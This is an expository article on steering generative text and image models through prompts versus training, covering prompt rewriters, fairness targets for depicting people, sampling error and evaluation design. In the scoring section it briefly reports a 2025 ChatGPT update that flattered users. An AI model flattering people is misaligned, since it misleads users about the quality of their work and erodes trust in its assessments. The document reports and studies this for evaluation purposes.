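# Controlling Generated Images and Text: Prompt-Level Steering Compared with Training Changes

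## What a prompt changes and what training changes

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a written request. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, which writes text, and DALL·E, which makes pictures. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs resemble the examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user.

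A developer can change a finished model's outputs by changing the text it receives, which is called prompt-level steering and leaves the weights as they are. The developer can also make a training change, which alters the weights through new data, further training or rewards.

### The generator as a conditional distribution

A generator usually returns different outputs for the same request because it draws each one at random from a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others. The standard notation for the probability of an output y is p_θ(y | s, x), where s is the developer's instruction, x is the user's request, and θ is the model's weights. In a chatbot, s is the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message.

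Complaints about a generator are often about this distribution, and no single output can prove them. The prompt "A portrait of a doctor" is underspecified because it leaves out the doctor's sex, which the picture has to show. If 95 out of 100 portraits show men, none of the 95 is a mistake on its own, and a developer who objects to the imbalance wants a different p_θ.

A text model builds y out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses them one at a time. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, write the probability of a whole output as a product with one factor per token. In the notation used here:

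p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) · p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · p_θ(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early word can affect the rest of the answer. Each token's probability also depends on s, x and θ, so changing any of them can change the output.

Editing the system prompt replaces s. A prompt rewriter, which is a rule or a language model that edits the user's request before it reaches the generator, replaces x. These changes affect only requests that use the edited system prompt or pass through the rewriter, so a second product running on the same model with its own system prompt is unaffected. Training replaces the weights θ, and the new weights apply to every later request, including those unrelated to the problem the developer wanted to fix.

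This arrangement causes trouble in practice partly because the system prompt s and the user's input x reach the model through the same channel. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that has no separate input for instructions. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, a transformer reads the system prompt, the user's input and its own unfinished response as one sequence. Any priority the model gives the developer's text over the user's therefore comes from training.

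Added words also shift the probabilities of the whole output, including parts that the words do not describe. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives an example in which the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the man was described as "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt gave no ethnicity for her. The effect did not appear when "African" replaced "Asian".

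### Two image pipelines

Image generators come in two common arrangements, and the same instruction takes a different route through each.

In the older one, a language model writes the prompt and a separate diffusion model draws the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text description, until an image is left. DALL·E 3 worked this way inside ChatGPT: the user talked to the language model GPT-4, and GPT-4 composed the text that went to the image model, adding detail where the request was vague. If x′ is the rewritten request, φ the weights of the language model and θ those of the image model, then

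p(y | s, x) = Σ p_φ(x′ | s, x) · p_θ(y | x′), summed over every possible rewrite x′.

The system prompt s appears only in the language model's factor, so it can influence the picture only through the words of x′. The image model's defaults determine whatever x′ doesn't specify.

*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) reports tests of DALL·E 3 that show what the language model and the image model each contribute. The language model expanded the request "generate a banana" into a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. It typically expanded a request for "a successful person" into a description of a figure in a tailored suit in a modern office with a view of the skyline. None of the 20 expanded prompts from this second request mentioned ethnicity, sex or age, yet all 20 images showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The suit and the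 office therefore came from the language model, while the race, sex and youth came from the image model. A developer who can read the expanded prompt, x′, can locate a fault in this way before trying to fix it.

In the newer arrangement, the language model itself makes the image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduced image generation as a native part of GPT-4o, which handles both text and images. The addendum describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and 4o image generation as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, each piece conditional on those before, as in the formula for text. The instruction and the conversation can then influence the picture directly, without first being turned into a written description, but there may be no intermediate text to inspect.

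Current products mix the two. In OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, a language model such as GPT-6 Astra calls a separately chosen image model, GPT Image 2.5, as a tool; a developer can also call the image model directly. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, the main language model still revises the prompt automatically, and the developer can read the result in a field named "revised_prompt". The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds reasoning, web search and tool use between the request and the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes checks by a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. The "prompt" in such a system may therefore consist of several texts, only one of which the user wrote.

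### How training sets the weights

A text model is first pretrained on a very large body of general text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the probability of the actual next token. This minimises the log loss summed over the text, −Σ log p_θ(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁). A model at this stage continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its data.

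Post-training covers all later training. It commonly starts with fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a request paired with a good response. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and the procedure changes θ to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, a second model that imitates those preferences, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise the wanted output, so nobody has to produce it as they do for fine-tuning. But it can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally.

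Developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions, including system prompts. Prompt-level steering therefore depends on earlier training, and models differ in how well they follow instructions.

A training change does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones that the model adds to them. This takes less compute than training every weight, and the new weights are easy to remove. LoRA still counts as a training change because it alters the function that maps text to output.

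Comparisons of prompting and training often include activation steering, which changes the model's internal values while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe its basic forms as adding a fixed vector to those values or clamping them to a set level along a chosen direction.

### The training distribution

The training distribution is the range of examples a model learned from, together with how often each kind occurs in it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a formal version. Suppose that every text comes from some source or task τ, such as a type of document or a way of answering, and that tasks occur with probability P(τ). The probability of a text x is then

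ξ(x) = ∫ P(x | τ) P(τ) dτ,

an average over all tasks, weighted by how common each one is. A model that has learned perfectly from such data reproduces ξ. This is why frequencies matter so much for underspecified prompts: where the request leaves a detail open, the model fills it in roughly as its data did.

Developers select training data from what they collect, so the training distribution differs from both the internet and the world. OpenAI's filters for explicit material, for example, had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broadest filters, partly to reduce the resulting bias against generating women.

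An output is far from the training distribution when the training data contained little or nothing like it. This can happen even when each of its features is common. Suppose two features each appear in one out of every thousand images in a set of a billion. If they occurred independently, about a thousand images would show both. But features in real pictures are rarely independent, so the true number could be a hundred thousand or zero. For example, there are many photographs of wine glasses and many of vessels full to the brim, but few of wine glasses full to the brim. To produce a rare combination, the model has to put familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way, despite its tendency to reproduce the common arrangement. It sometimes succeeds, but the result may be unwanted, as when Google's Gemini drew racially varied German soldiers of the Second World War in early 2024.

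Researchers have no agreed measure of this distance for a large commercial model, so in practice a developer finds out by trying. Genewein and colleagues note that the pretraining distribution of such a model is known only implicitly, which makes it hard to decide what counts as substantially new.

### What a prompt can do with fixed weights

Whether some prompt could produce the wanted output, given a model as it stands, is partly a mathematical matter. Petrov and colleagues approached it through attention, the step in a transformer where each position in the text gathers information from other positions. Position i gives position j a share A_ij of its attention, and the shares add up to one. The authors placed a prefix in front of the text and worked out the new shares:

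A′_ij = A_ij · (1 − A′_i0),

where A′_i0 is the attention that now goes to the prefix. All the old shares shrink by the same factor. If the word "tomato" attended twice as much to "salad" as to "plate", it still does so after any prefix whatever. The output of the attention step becomes a blend of the old output and a vector that comes from the prefix alone. Further training can change the shares themselves.

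They tested the consequence on a very small transformer that had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning, which optimises a prefix of arbitrary numbers at every layer and is thus more powerful than any prefix of real words, reached 0%. When a model had already learned four tasks but had no indication of which one the user wanted, a prefix selected the right task with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper model also performed a new task that combined two it had learned, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which required a skill it had not learned. LoRA taught a four-layer model to do this with 92% accuracy, using no more adjustable numbers than a prefix had.

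So a prompt can pick out or combine what a model has already learned, but it may fail to add anything new. The proof covers only attention within a single layer, however, and Petrov and colleagues also show that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next. In later work they found that specially constructed weights would let a prefix produce almost any behaviour. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the explanation more directly. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably and still performed badly, which suggests that fixed attention is not the cause of the weakness. The sorting result still holds as a demonstration in a toy model, but it cannot establish how many skills a large commercial model lacks altogether and how many it seldom shows.

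Genewein and colleagues treat the prompt as evidence. Their ideal model is a Bayesian predictor that takes the training distribution as its prior over possible tasks and updates on the prompt. They trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins with different biases, all equally likely, and then tried to prompt the networks to predict one particular coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long enough run of flips from that coin would work, because the model's belief would narrow to the right bias. They searched every possible sequence of six flips and found none that was sufficient, but a "soft prompt" of six optimised vectors, which users can't type, was.

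The next target was a mixture, with half the sequences from a coin with a 20% bias and half from a coin with an 80% bias. No prefix produced this mixture, and lengthening the soft prompt from 6 vectors to 25 did not help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both produced it. Prefixes fail because more evidence narrows the model's belief around one value, and with this prior no run of flips can leave that belief split between two separate values.

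The result assumes a predictor close to the Bayesian ideal and a very plain training distribution, whereas a language model's training data contains many instructions such as "choose one of these at random". Genewein and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently rich predictor can imitate any computable mixture, though the prompt may have to be enormous. Randomly rewriting the prompt is another way around the obstacle, and it needs no training. In the two-stage image pipeline, the sum over rewrites x′ is itself a mixture. If the rewriter, outside the image model, randomly chooses whether the prompt specifies a woman or a man, it supplies the variety that a fixed prompt might not.

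Yu and colleagues derive how length limits the control that ordinary text prompts have over a fixed transformer. If the output grows much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect per token approaches zero, even when it strongly shapes the opening. If the prompt is far longer than the output, it outweighs the request, and the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. A prompt whose length keeps pace with the output can avoid both problems, at least in some models. These results apply to sufficiently extreme lengths, so they cannot be used to predict where in a long answer a given system prompt will stop having much effect. The paper's experiments are only small illustrations.

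The same paper proves that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt may exist.

Yu and colleagues also show that, in general, a prompt's success on a set of examples carries over to new requests only if the number of examples grows at least in proportion to the prompt's length. Their guarantee is very cautious. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula requires nearly 900,000 examples. The number is so large because the guarantee also covers a developer who searches all possible prompts and keeps whichever scores best on the same examples. For a prompt fixed in advance and tested on fresh requests, the standard statistical bound requires about 185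 examples for the same margin and confidence.

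## Stating the wanted output and measuring what the model does now

A complaint such as "the people should be more varied" or "the chatbot flatters too much" indicates how the output should change, but not by how much. Before changing a prompt or a model's weights, a developer has to turn the complaint into a statement that a test could prove wrong. For images, the statement might be that when a request names an occupation but not the person's sex, between 40% and 60% of the pictures show women. This specifies which requests to test, what to look for in each picture and which results pass.

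### Three sets of test prompts

With only one set of test prompts, a crude solution can look like a success. An instruction to show women in half of all pictures would pass a test that only asks for pictures of doctors and engineers, but it would also put women among the founding fathers of the United States. Testing with three sets of prompts guards against this.

| Prompt set | Image example | Text example | Wanted result |
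|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that should change | "A portrait of a doctor" | A user shares a weak business plan and asks for an opinion | Outputs move to the target |
| Requests that must not change | "The founding fathers" | A user shares a correct proof and asks whether it is right | Outputs stay as they were |
| Requests that already specify the detail | "A portrait of a male doctor" | A user asks only for the plan's strengths | Outputs follow the request |

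The requests whose outputs must not change measure spillover, so some of them should have nothing to do with the complaint, such as requests for landscapes or computer code. A chatbot that criticised everything would do well on the weak business plan and fail on the correct proof. Some requests are hard to classify, such as "a surgeon in the 1950s", which doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, although most surgeons then were men. The developer has to decide which group such a request belongs in before seeing any results.

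The developer should first run all three sets on the unchanged model, because some outputs may already have the wanted feature. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a study of activation steering, excludes such cases because success in them would not show that the steering worked. Its example is steering a model towards a formal, academic tone when the request is to summarise an academic paper. Excluding requests based on one output each can mislead, however, because outputs vary by chance, and some requests whose first output lacked the feature will produce it the second time without any intervention. The developer can measure the size of this effect by running the unchanged model again on the selected requests.

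### Choosing the target

The range of 40% to 60% assumes that equal numbers are the goal, which is open to dispute. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey, distinguishes three aims. Demographic parity means equal shares for every group. Proportional representation means matching an outside statistic, such as the makeup of a country's workforce. Performance parity means that the pictures are equally good and equally faithful to the request, whichever group they show.

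Equal shares are easy to state and do not carry past exclusion from a job into new pictures, but they can make a rare sight look common. Only 4% of construction labourers in the United States are women, for example. Workforce figures avoid that problem, but the developer must then pick a country, a year and an occupational category. The category can be unclear. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion with US workforce data. The prompt "cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women) or a housekeeping cleaner (about 89% women), and the paper used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew women in only 8% to 20% of these pictures, which is too few by any of the three figures. A model that drew women in 60% would show too many by the janitor figure and too few by the housekeeping figure.

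The choice of target can also change which model looks better. Gupta and Brown calculated each model's average distance from an even split over 20 occupations. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium averaged 29.1 points, no better than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 28.9. But the newer model was clearly closer to the workforce data, underrepresenting women by an average of 20.4 points, compared with 27.1 for the older one. The two measures give different results because a model that draws 87% of nurses as women matches the US workforce but is 37 points from an even split.

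Developers can also compare a model's output with its training data. Smith and colleagues mention a generator that drew women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, although the share in the training data was 25%. This comparison helps find the cause of an imbalance, but the training data are a poor target when the developer objects to the data themselves.

According to Smith and colleagues, researchers mostly do not justify their targets, and many report the distance from a target without saying how much is acceptable. They call this "target fairness", as opposed to "threshold fairness", which adds a tolerance and a rule for passing. They also warn that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly. Measurement cannot settle which target is right, but a developer who writes down the target, the reason for it and the tolerance in advance is less free to pick whichever comparison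 makes the result look good.

### OpenAI's test of 4o image generation

In March 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o's new image generation with DALL·E 3. It used underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and reported three figures for each attribute:

- The class distribution is the share of people in each category.
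- The frequency of mixed outputs is the proportion of prompts for which the 20 attempts produced more than one category.
- Shannon entropy measures how evenly the people are spread over the categories.

For k categories with shares p₁ to p_k, the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k.

It is 0 when everyone falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. The results for pictures of individuals are below, along with those of a separate test for ahistorical changes.

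| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for sex | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Expected attributes in the ahistorical test | 92% | 97% |

Groups were more balanced from the start. The share of men in them fell from 61% to 56%, and the entropy for sex rose from 0.82 to 0.95.

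The ahistorical test used requests such as "the founding fathers", for which a realistic picture leaves no choice of race or sex. The score is the percentage of pictures with the expected attributes. The error rate fell from 8% to 3% even as the other pictures became more varied. OpenAI considers this test saturated, meaning it can no longer measure much improvement. Researchers outside the company have built another benchmark for historical accuracy, DoFaiR. OpenAI expects the model to obey users who specify race or sex, but its bias evaluation doesn't score such requests.

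Entropy measures how even the shares are, regardless of which groups hold them. The entropy for race nearly tripled, yet the share of East Asian people among individuals fell from 7% to 2%, while that of Black people rose from 0% to 19%. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, so trying to maximize it means aiming for equal shares. OpenAI writes that its data do not imply any single correct balance, but it also lists higher entropy as a goal for future work.

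OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 report tests for prohibited content, but neither reports how the model represents people, so the March 2025 figures may not hold for the current models.

### Variation within and between prompts

OpenAI's figures for the share of men and for entropy seem to conflict. A split of 79% to 21% has an entropy of

−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74,

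far above the reported 0.27. The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then took the average. In that case many prompts gave nearly all men or nearly all women, and most of the variety came from differences between prompts. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not explain how it combined the prompts.

The frequency of mixed outputs supports the same conclusion without relying on entropy. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman on each attempt, only 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.9% of prompts would produce men in all 20 attempts, and about 99% would produce both sexes. The actual figure for both sexes was 46%.

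Pooling results from different prompts can mislead. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) sent four nearly synonymous prompts for a photorealistic person to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 400 times each. The model drew men in 99.2% of the pictures for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". Across all four prompts, 70.6% of the pictures showed men, which gives an entropy of 0.87, but the four separate entropies average only 0.57. Pooling different models can mislead even more. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women in 93.7% of its pictures and GPT Image 1.5 in 29.4%, so the combined figure of 61.5% describes neither model.

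If each request should give varied results, the target has to apply to each prompt. Otherwise a model that always drew engineers as men and nurses as women could meet an overall target of 50% women. Pictures of several people need a further measure. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that some methods improve the overall balance by shifting everyone in a picture the same way, so one picture might show only women and the next only men. They therefore measure diversity within each picture separately from the overall balance.

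### Sampling error

A small sample can miss a group. If a group makes up 10% of the model's output, the chance that it appears in none of 20 pictures is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. It takes 29 pictures to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the group makes up only 1% of the output.

The frequency of mixed outputs also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. A prompt that produces a woman 5% of the time has a 64% chance of counting as mixed after 20 pictures and an over 99% chance after 100. Frequencies from two tests are comparable only if both tests used the same number of attempts.

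For a share p in a sample of n independent pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

When p is 50%, this comes to about 22 percentage points for 20 pictures, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400. (The earlier figure of 185 examples for a ten-point margin comes from a more cautious bound that does not rely on this approximation.) Detecting a change takes larger samples. A developer needs about 460 independent pictures from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 86% to 79%.

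Pictures from the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If all the pictures from any given prompt showed people of the same sex, 2,000 pictures from 100 prompts would be no more informative about prompts in general than one picture from each prompt. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in its bias test or any margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how precise its comparison of 86% and 79% is.

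Small samples also make it hard to tell how much the wording of a prompt matters. Gupta and Brown tried five wordings for each occupation, with 20 pictures per wording. The share of men varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model. At the shares they observed, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to roughly 10 points, so noise may account for much of this variation. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role. With 67 pictures of each kind, the difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The differences Balestrio found, with 400 pictures per prompt, are far too large to be due to chance.

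### Errors in labelling pictures

A person or a program has to label the people in the pictures, and automatic labels contain errors that do not cancel out. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 pictures with three image models and had two people label them by sex. On average, 12.48% of the pictures were unusable, for example because they showed several people, nobody or no visible face.

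Lyu and colleagues then tested seven automatic detectors on the same pictures. One overestimated a model's bias by 26.95%, enough to change the ranking of the three models. Its labels were 98.2% accurate on the pictures it kept, but it had discarded 80.9% of the clear pictures. A detector can therefore label the pictures it keeps accurately and still give a wrong estimate of bias.

All seven detectors recognised men more reliably than women. Face++, a commercial service, was right about 98.12% of the men and 77.06% of the women. In a perfectly balanced set it would label only about 39.5% of the people as women. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

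true share of women = (measured share − f) / (a − f),

where a is the proportion of women whom the detector labels as women and f is the proportion of men whom it labels as women. Using the same detector before and after a change does not remove the problem, because it shrinks the measured change by the factor a − f, which is about 0.75 for Face++.

Even rare detector errors can distort the measured frequency of mixed outputs. FairFace, one of the better detectors in the test, mislabelled 1.3% of men. If its errors are independent, it will label at least one man as a woman in 23% of all-male sets of 20 pictures, and each of those sets will count as mixed.

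The error rates have to come from pictures like those in the test, so someone must label a sample by hand. One member of Gupta and Brown's team checked 50 pictures and agreed with the detector on 48. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be about 14%. Hand labels also record only how a person looks to an observer, and these studies allowed just two sexes.

### Scoring text

A text can have the wanted feature and still be useless, so a score for text has to cover more than the target. In the AXBENCH benchmark of Wu and colleagues, a language model acts as judge and gives each response 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it expresses the target (C), how closely it relates to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F). The total is the harmonic mean,

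O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5. As any score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and pulls the total toward zero, so a response with a zero on any scale gets a total of zero. An ordinary average would give scores of 2, 2 and 0 a total of 1.33, so gibberish full of the wanted words could score higher than a passable answer with a 1 on every scale.

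*Steerable by Design* (2026) reports such gibberish from a small language model under a simple form of activation steering. Doubling the steering strength raised the target score from 0.50 to 0.82, but the combined score for fluency and relevance fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At even higher strengths, the judge still detected the target in text that was no longer coherent.

The order of calculation also matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results. Suppose half of the responses express the target but are not fluent (2, 2, 0), and the other half are fluent but lack the target (0, 2, 2). Every response correctly scores zero. Averaging each scale first would give 1, 2 and 1, which have a misleading harmonic mean of 1.2.

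For a complaint about flattery, the developer must define the target scale carefully. A response might score 2 if its assessment matches the quality of the work and 0 if it gives undeserved praise. Scoring responses only by how few compliments they contain would favour needless harshness.

The harmonic mean covers only requests where the developer wants the target to appear, so spillover needs separate tests. Yang and colleagues ask the changed model and the original the same questions, on topics such as general knowledge, mathematics and safety, and report the difference. This can reveal only the side effects that someone thought to test for. For example, when OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

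Language models also make mistakes as judges. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares a model's scores with those of human raters. The rank correlation was about 0.55 for both target and relevance, but only 0.19 for fluency, where the model's scores were also a third of a point lower on average. The weak correlation may partly reflect the coarse scale, since a few disagreements can lower it sharply when most responses deserve the same score. Scoring too strictly does little harm if the judge does so consistently and scores both versions of a model. The weak correlation is a bigger problem, because the fluency scores could miss damage to the writing. One safeguard is to include items with known scores, such as a response that repeats the same sentence three times and must receive 0 for fluency.

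A developer who tries many changes and keeps the one that scores best will tend to overestimate it, because its score is partly luck. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the steering strength using half of their test requests and report the score on the other half. Yang and colleagues choose the strength using all their test requests, and acknowledge that this may make some of their results too optimistic.

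## Rewriting prompts for an image generator

Once a developer has set a target and measured the current outputs, it is often easiest to change the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Developers use prompt rewriters to add detail, so that the picture looks better or comes closer to what the user meant. They also use them for diversity interventions, which are instructions added to a request so that the people shown vary in sex or ethnicity. A single rewriter often does both.

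### The steps of a rewrite

For the request "A portrait of a doctor", a rewriter that aims for equal numbers of women and men would work as follows:

1. It checks whether the request is underspecified: will the picture show a person, and does the request leave the person's sex open? "A portrait of a male doctor" should go through unchanged.
2. It decides what to add, for example by choosing "woman" or "man" at random with equal probability.
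3. It writes the new prompt. The simplest method appends a word. A language model can instead compose a full description, such as a woman doctor in a white coat in a hospital corridor.
4. The image model draws the picture from the new prompt.
5. The product shows the new prompt to the user or hides it.

A developer can test the first three steps without generating any pictures. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI measured whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and how often each race and gender appeared in the rewritten text.

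### The words added to DALL·E 2 prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3, to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what the technique did to those prompts.

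Users who typed unfinished sentences inferred that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes tests by Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe. He asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". The system had probably added these words to the end of each prompt, where they completed the sentence and became the text of the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text was rare in generated images unless the prompt contained it, which makes coincidence improbable.

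An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The system chose a description at random for each request, which gives a mixture that a single fixed prompt might not produce. OpenAI chose the makeup of the world's population as the target, rather than equal shares or the workforce of a particular country.

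OpenAI reported that after the change, users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not publish the two rates behind this figure. If 12 is the ratio of two percentages, the first was at most about 8%, but the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure compares users' judgements, not each group's share of the images, so it does not show whether the groups appeared in the intended proportions. It also does not show whether the change altered images that should have stayed the same.

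### Long captions and expanded prompts in DALL·E 3

With DALL·E 3, prompt rewriting became part of how the image model was meant to work. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that image models ignore parts of a prompt because of the captions in their training data. Internet captions usually name the main subject but leave out the background, any visible text, and the number, position and colours of objects. Many are advertisements or jokes that barely describe the picture.

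The team therefore trained a captioner (a model that describes pictures), fine-tuned it to write long, detailed descriptions, and ran it on every image in the training set. To test the effect, they trained three otherwise identical image models: one on the original captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% long synthetic captions. They scored the models' images with CLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture matches a text. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the first when tested on original captions, and markedly better when tested on long ones. Higher proportions of long captions also improved scores, so OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions.

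Training on long descriptions created a new difficulty, because an image model adapts to every regularity in its captions. For example, a model that has only seen captions beginning with a space works badly on prompts without one. Similarly, a short request such as "a bird scaring a scarecrow" is far from the training distribution of a model that has mostly seen long descriptions. Betker and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4 expand each request into a description of 15 to 80 words, similar to the training captions. GPT-4 turned the scarecrow request into a scene with a large bird swooping over a sunlit field. It also recovered the meaning of a badly misspelt request for a small boat.

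The expansion helped DALL·E 3 much more than it helped models without its training. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a version of GPT-4 that can read images judged whether each picture matched the original short prompt.

| Image model | Correct with short prompts | Correct with expanded prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
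| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

The larger gain fits the idea that expansion moves a request towards the training distribution. But DALL·E 3 differed from DALL·E 2 in many other ways, and a stronger model might make better use of detail regardless of the captions it was trained on. The judge was also no better than chance on some tasks, including counting objects.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI used the same rewriting step to make pictures of people more diverse. Pictures from an early trial showed mostly young white women, so OpenAI tuned the system prompt containing GPT-4's instructions for rewriting requests. It scored several arrangements by how closely the rewritten prompts followed its policy, on a scale meaningful only for comparisons. Tuning the system prompt raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite raised it to 75.3 when GPT-4 did the rewriting and to 77.1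 when a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with only the tuned system prompt, which gave about a fifth of the largest improvement it had measured, and cited latency, performance and user experience as its reasons.

### Rewriters in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train language models to rewrite prompts. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe the method Tencent used for its image model HunyuanImage 2.1. They fine-tuned a small language model on 485,119 examples, each with a short prompt, a chain of reasoning and an expanded prompt, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the rewriter produced eight versions of each prompt, the image model generated an image from each, and an evaluator scored the images on 24 criteria such as negation, counting and visible text. They used the scores to update only the rewriter's weights,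 so the image model is still steered at the prompt level, although this depends on training another model.

The rewriter raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The gains were largest for unusual comparisons (17.3 points, with prompts such as a lake shaped like a guitar), impossible scenes (17.2) and counting (15.0). Accuracy fell in two of the 24 categories, by less than a point each.

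To create training examples for their prompt rewriter, Alibaba's developers start with detailed image descriptions, remove details such as lighting and layout, and reword the rest as a casual request, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The rewriter then learns to restore the missing details. The report illustrates the benefit with sample pictures but gives no measurements. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes two rewriters for one image model: a small, fast one that writes 400 to 600 tokens, and one that reasons before it writes.

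Two later papers do measure the benefit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, trained rewriters to imitate detailed captions of well-designed pictures, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, used an existing language model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-32B. They separated prompts that only need more detail from prompts whose content the system has to infer. One prompt of the second kind was "A cherry tree in winter". The image model drew spring blossoms when given the original prompt, while the rewritten prompt specified bare branches.

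| Rewriter | Image model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Requirements met, prompts needing detail | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Requirements met, prompts needing inference | 37.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Requirements met, prompts needing detail | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Requirements met, prompts needing inference | 42.0% | 61.6% |
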